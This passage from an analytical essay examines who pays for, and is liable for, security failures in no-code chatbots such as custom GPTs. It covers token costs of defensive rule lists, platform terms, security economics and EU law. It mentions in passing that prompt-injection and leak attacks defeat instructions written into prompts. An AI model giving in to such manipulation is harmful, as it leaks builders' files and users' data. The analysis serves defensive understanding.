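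Who loses from a breach depends on what leaks. The lecturer would have to replace a leaked answer key, leaked marks would violate the students' privacy, and a leaked textbook can reduce sales for a publisher that doesn't know the chatbot exists. Users' queries can leak too. Wei and colleagues found that 738 of 1,568 GPTs with external services collected users' queries. They conclude that the user alone bears the risk of a leak because OpenAI doesn't verify how those services handle data.

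### What a long list of rules costs

Of these costs, the price of extra tokens is the easiest to calculate. Uppala, whose written lists of permitted tools did not stop every attack, estimates that such a list for 500 tools would take about 25,000 tokens per request. At 10,000 requests a day, that comes to

25,000 × 10,000 = 250 million tokens a day

OpenAI charges Enterprise customers who pay by the token $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to its November 2026 rate card. At that price, the list alone would cost $500 a day, or $182,500 a year.

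Caching can reduce this considerably. The provider keeps a processed copy of the text at the start of a request and reuses it when the next request starts with the same text. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens for reused text, so if every request used the cache, the list would cost $25 a day, or $9,125 a year. If only a share h of requests did, and the rest paid the ordinary price, the daily cost in dollars would be

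250 × [0.10h + 2.00(1 − h)]

This gives $72.50 when nine requests in ten use the cache and $262.50 when half do.

Some providers also charge for storing the text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same $2.00 and $0.10 rates, but storing text costs $2.50 per million tokens for five minutes or $4.00 for an hour. Storing the list again every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would bring the daily total to about $42, while storing it once an hour would bring it to about $27, despite the higher storage price.

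The choice of model can affect the cost as much as caching does. OpenAI's *Pricing* page for programmers in September 2026 listed a million input tokens at $0.20 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $10.00 with GPT-6 Astra, so the uncached list would cost between $50 and $2,500 a day. A builder who picks a cheap model may get one that follows the list less reliably, though Uppala found no dependable link between a model's general ability and how well it follows the list.

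The figure of 25,000 tokens is an estimate, and probably a high one. It is based on 50 tokens per tool, which is more than necessary if the list contains only names. A list of permitted tools also needn't include the forbidden ones. However, the estimate leaves out the tools' descriptions, which the model also has to read.

Uppala's software filter needs no list in the prompt and had a median processing time of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine. An organisation spending $500 a day on the list's tokens could pay a programmer to build and maintain such a filter from the savings, but one spending $25 a day with caching probably couldn't. Caching therefore removes much of the financial argument for software enforcement, but doesn't weaken the security argument.

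Most no-code chatbots are much smaller than this. If the course assistant received 200 messages a day, the lecturer's adding a 300-token warning would cost 12 cents a day at $2.00 per million tokens, even without caching. The risk of false refusals is a better reason to keep the rules short.

### Who pays for usage

On a personal ChatGPT plan, each user has their own account and any subscription is a flat fee, so a long warning adds nothing to the builder's bill. OpenAI pays for the extra computing. On the Enterprise plans that charge by the token, the employer pays for both the builder's instructions and the user's messages. The employer can set budgets for the workspace and limits for individual users.

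Microsoft has moved part of Copilot Studio from flat charges towards metered ones. In early 2025, it counted each answer written by a model as two messages, so longer instructions did not raise the charge. It now uses Copilot Credits, which cost $0.01 each on the pay-as-you-go plan. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*, the number of credits depends partly on the agent's harness, the software that lets it plan, keep track of context and use tools. With the GitHub Copilot harness, which is meant for complex tasks, the charge varies with the model, running time, context and tools. Agents on the simpler harnesses cost nothing extra when people with a Microsoft Copilot licence use them in Microsoft's own channels, within fair-use limits.

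With the GitHub Copilot harness, Microsoft also charges for writing an agent in ordinary language, evaluating it and trying it in the preview. Manual configuration that doesn't involve a language model is free, so a builder pays nothing to set up a sign-in requirement by hand but has to pay to test a written rule. If each test used five credits (an invented figure), the 300 successful tests needed to lower the bound on failures to 1% would cost $15, and the 3,000 needed for 0.1% would cost $150. These are small sums for a university, but paying for each test gives a builder a reason to stop early.

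Some smaller platforms pay the token costs themselves. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* advertises a plan for answering customers at $299 a month for 500 credits. Each ticket or chat uses one credit, or about 60 cents, including the model. If a builder on such a platform added 25,000 tokens of rules, a chat with ten requests would cost the platform an extra 50 cents at $2.00 per million tokens, which is most of what it earns from the chat. Caching would reduce this to about 7 cents. A platform that charges this way has a direct reason to make protection use fewer tokens, whereas one that charges by the token earns more when instructions are long. Competition works against the incentive to keep instructions long, and the steep discounts for cached text suggest that it has some effect.

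A flat price per chat doesn't protect the builder from abuse. Someone with a simple script could open 500 chats and use up a month's credits. On Copilot Studio's pay-as-you-go plan, the organisation would get a larger bill instead. Microsoft pools credits across an organisation, so a flood of messages to one chatbot can also use up credits bought for others. Administrators can set spending limits, but a chatbot that reaches its limit stops working for the students who need it. Requiring users to sign in and limiting how many messages each can send would stop much of this abuse without shutting out everyone else.

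### What the platforms promise

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the builder of a custom GPT "solely responsible" for the GPT's content, actions and configuration, and for any output based on them. OpenAI advises people to use only GPTs they know and trust, and may remove a GPT at any time without notice.

Under OpenAI's terms, a builder who shares a GPT gives its users an irrevocable licence to use, copy and distribute the builder's content to the extent that it appears in the GPT's output. If a student gets the lecturer's assistant to print the answer key, the student might claim a licence to pass it on. OpenAI also forbids using its services to violate anyone's rights, which could count against the student. But its specific ban on bypassing protective measures refers to measures that OpenAI has put in place, which may not include an instruction the lecturer wrote into the prompt. If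 the file belongs to a publisher who never agreed to the upload, the builder presumably has no right to license it.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI provides its services "as is" and does not guarantee that content will be secure. It excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone who paid $20 a month, the limit would be $240, which would cover little of the cost of new problem sets. Businesses and organisations that use the services under these terms must also indemnify OpenAI, covering its costs if a third party sues over their use. These terms apply only as far as local law allows.

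OpenAI in turn promises to cover enterprise customers, but only against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, and with several exceptions. One exception is for customers who had no right to use the material they put in, such as a lecturer who uploaded a pirated textbook. The promise doesn't cover a claim by a student whose marks have leaked. Preview features, which included workspace agents at their launch, come with no indemnity and no guarantee that content will be secure.

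Few builders are likely to have worked all this out before accepting the terms. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer and raised new concerns about responsibility, liability and consumers' rights. Earlier research had found that people don't understand such terms well, even though the terms are legally binding.

When the provider runs the software, Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* leaves the customer responsible for its data, its settings and who can use the service. For AI, Microsoft says that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. It recommends starting with ready-made products because they require the least expertise from the customer.

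This division is reasonable between two organisations, but it doesn't settle who is responsible within the customer's. The lecturer writes the access rule, an administrator controls the settings, and an outside firm may manage both for a small college. Microsoft says that administrators should not be solely responsible for security, and offers tools for builders as well. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes how a client that doesn't know who is responsible for the risks of AI can assume that its IT provider is handling them.

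Some controls also require a more expensive plan. For example, sharing a custom GPT directly with chosen people requires a managed workspace. OpenAI's terms mention user activity logs for administrators of Enterprise plans but not for those of the Business plan. Microsoft, by contrast, charges extra for wider sharing. A Microsoft Copilot licence covers agents used within the organisation, but publishing an agent on an outside website or app requires a separate Copilot Studio plan, according to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organisation*. In the US, that plan costs $200 a month per pack of 25,000 credits. On price alone, a lecturer using custom GPTs had a reason to share too widely, while one using Copilot Studio has a reason to keep the chatbot inside the university.

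### Whether those who could prevent a loss bear it

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security often fails because the people able to protect a system don't suffer when it fails. He gave the example of fraud at cash machines. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint, the bank had to prove the customer wrong in the United States, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. The European banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks.

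The argument can be written as an inequality. Suppose that a precaution costs c and reduces the expected loss to everyone by L. It is worth taking if L > c. But someone who bears only a share s of the loss, and thinks only of their own interests, will take it only if

sL > c

Suppose proper access checks would take the lecturer ten hours to arrange and make a leak 20 percentage points less likely. If the answer key leaked, the lecturer would spend 80 hours rewriting, so the checks would save an expected 16 hours and be worth arranging. A leak of the marks database might take up 20 hours of the lecturer's time and one hour of each of the 300 students' time. The checks would then save an expected 64 hours in total, but only four of those would be the lecturer's. A lecturer who considered only their own time would therefore arrange the checks for the answer key but not for the marks.

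These numbers are invented, and most lecturers care about their students' privacy. Still, the argument fits some of what researchers have found. Builders uploaded textbooks whose leak would mainly hurt the publishers. OpenAI could change how GPTs handle files for every builder at once, but under its terms it bears little of the loss from a leak. Neither fact proves that incentives were the cause, because the builders may have known nothing about the risk and OpenAI may have had more urgent work.

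Anderson also compared the software market to the market for used cars. If buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, they won't pay more for the secure one, and sellers have little reason to provide it. A builder comparing two no-code platforms can see their prices and features but not how often each one's model reveals a passcode. This may help explain why platforms advertise administrator controls, which a large customer can inspect, more than how well the model follows instructions.

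Platforms do bear some losses, however, and they invest in protection. A serious leak damages their reputation, and large employers can switch to a competitor. OpenAI pays to train its models to prioritise builders' instructions over users', and Microsoft announced a set of managed security features for Copilot Studio in 2025. Platforms therefore have some reason to act, contrary to a simple version of Anderson's argument. But they have more reason to protect a customer with thousands of licences than a lecturer on a personal account, and they offer the larger customer stronger controls.

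A platform could also reply that only builders know what their chatbots have to protect. OpenAI can't tell that one of the lecturer's files is an answer key, or that teaching assistants may see it and students may not. If OpenAI had to compensate builders for every leak, they would have less reason to be careful about what they uploaded. OpenAI would probably respond by raising prices or banning sensitive files, so other builders' carelessness would also hurt the lecturer, who only wants a tutoring chatbot.

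A lecturer who builds a chatbot knows who may see its file but has no setting in which to specify this. The platform could provide the setting but wouldn't know how to fill it in. A leak becomes unlikely only if both do their part, and neither has much reason to if the other bears the whole loss. It would make more sense for the platform to pay when a control doesn't work as described, and for the builder to pay when they ignore an available control.

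Microsoft's shared responsibility model comes closer to this than OpenAI's terms for builders do. Holding the builder responsible can still be fair when a control is missing. The lecturer, for example, could have left out the answer key without losing anything. The case for making the platform pay is stronger where the builder could not have avoided the loss, as with Passion.io's database, or where the platform implied protection it did not provide.

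### What the law assigns to whom

Contracts between a platform and its customers don't settle what either owes to other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, but another page of the airline's website said he could not apply after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

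The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than a leak. It would be most relevant to a company whose chatbot wrongly tells a legitimate customer that they aren't entitled to something. It would help a customer who talked a travel agent chatbot into a $0 trip much less, because the passenger won by showing that he reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. The tribunal also didn't have to decide whether the airline could recover its loss from the employee who set up the chatbot or the company that supplied it.

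The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main EU law covering leaked personal data. It places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When a lecturer builds a chatbot for a course, the controller is normally the university. The controller must take security measures appropriate to the risk and report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. People who suffer harm can claim compensation, and a regulator can fine an organisation for inadequate security, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

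A leak doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But in a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the data controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. A university whose only measure was an instruction to the model to check a student's name would probably struggle to prove this, because such instructions have often failed in published tests.

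The GDPR can also apply to an individual builder. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but that doesn't cover someone who publishes a chatbot containing other people's data publicly online. A lecturer who puts student records into a personal account against the university's rules might become a controller too. The students could be worse off even without a leak, because OpenAI's terms for individuals allow it to use uploaded content to improve its models unless the account holder opts out.

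The EU's AI Act applies to individuals as well as companies if they provide an AI system under their own name or use one for their work. For most chatbots, its main requirement, which has applied since August 2, 2026, is that people know they are talking to a machine. This is easy to meet inside ChatGPT. The Act doesn't require an ordinary chatbot to keep its instructions secret or check passcodes.

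The marking assistant is a harder case, because the Act treats systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk unless they do only a narrow or preparatory task. Someone who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on a provider's duties, including protecting the system against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. Those duties could fall on the university or on a freelance builder who sells the assistant, depending on who puts it into service. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as education to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

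The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of digital products that they supply commercially. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of their other duties begin on December 11, 2027. An individual can be a manufacturer, but the Act will probably reach few no-code builders because it generally doesn't cover services that run only on a website. It does cover online processing that a product needs in order to work. The Act also defines software as computer code, so if a freelancer sold a plugin made up entirely of English instructions, a court might have to decide whether it was software.

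The new Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect, because it treats software as a product even when the supplier runs it online. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, two days before most custom GPTs are due to retire, so it is more relevant to their replacements. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also can't limit its liability by contract, so a $100 cap would not hold against such a claim. An individual could be liable for a chatbot supplied commercially, but probably not for one shared as a hobby.

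The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Weak security can make a product defective, so the directive could apply if an attacker got a health chatbot to give dangerous advice that hurt a patient. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. A student whose marks leaked would therefore need to claim under the GDPR, and the lecturer couldn't claim under the directive for the hours spent writing new problem sets.
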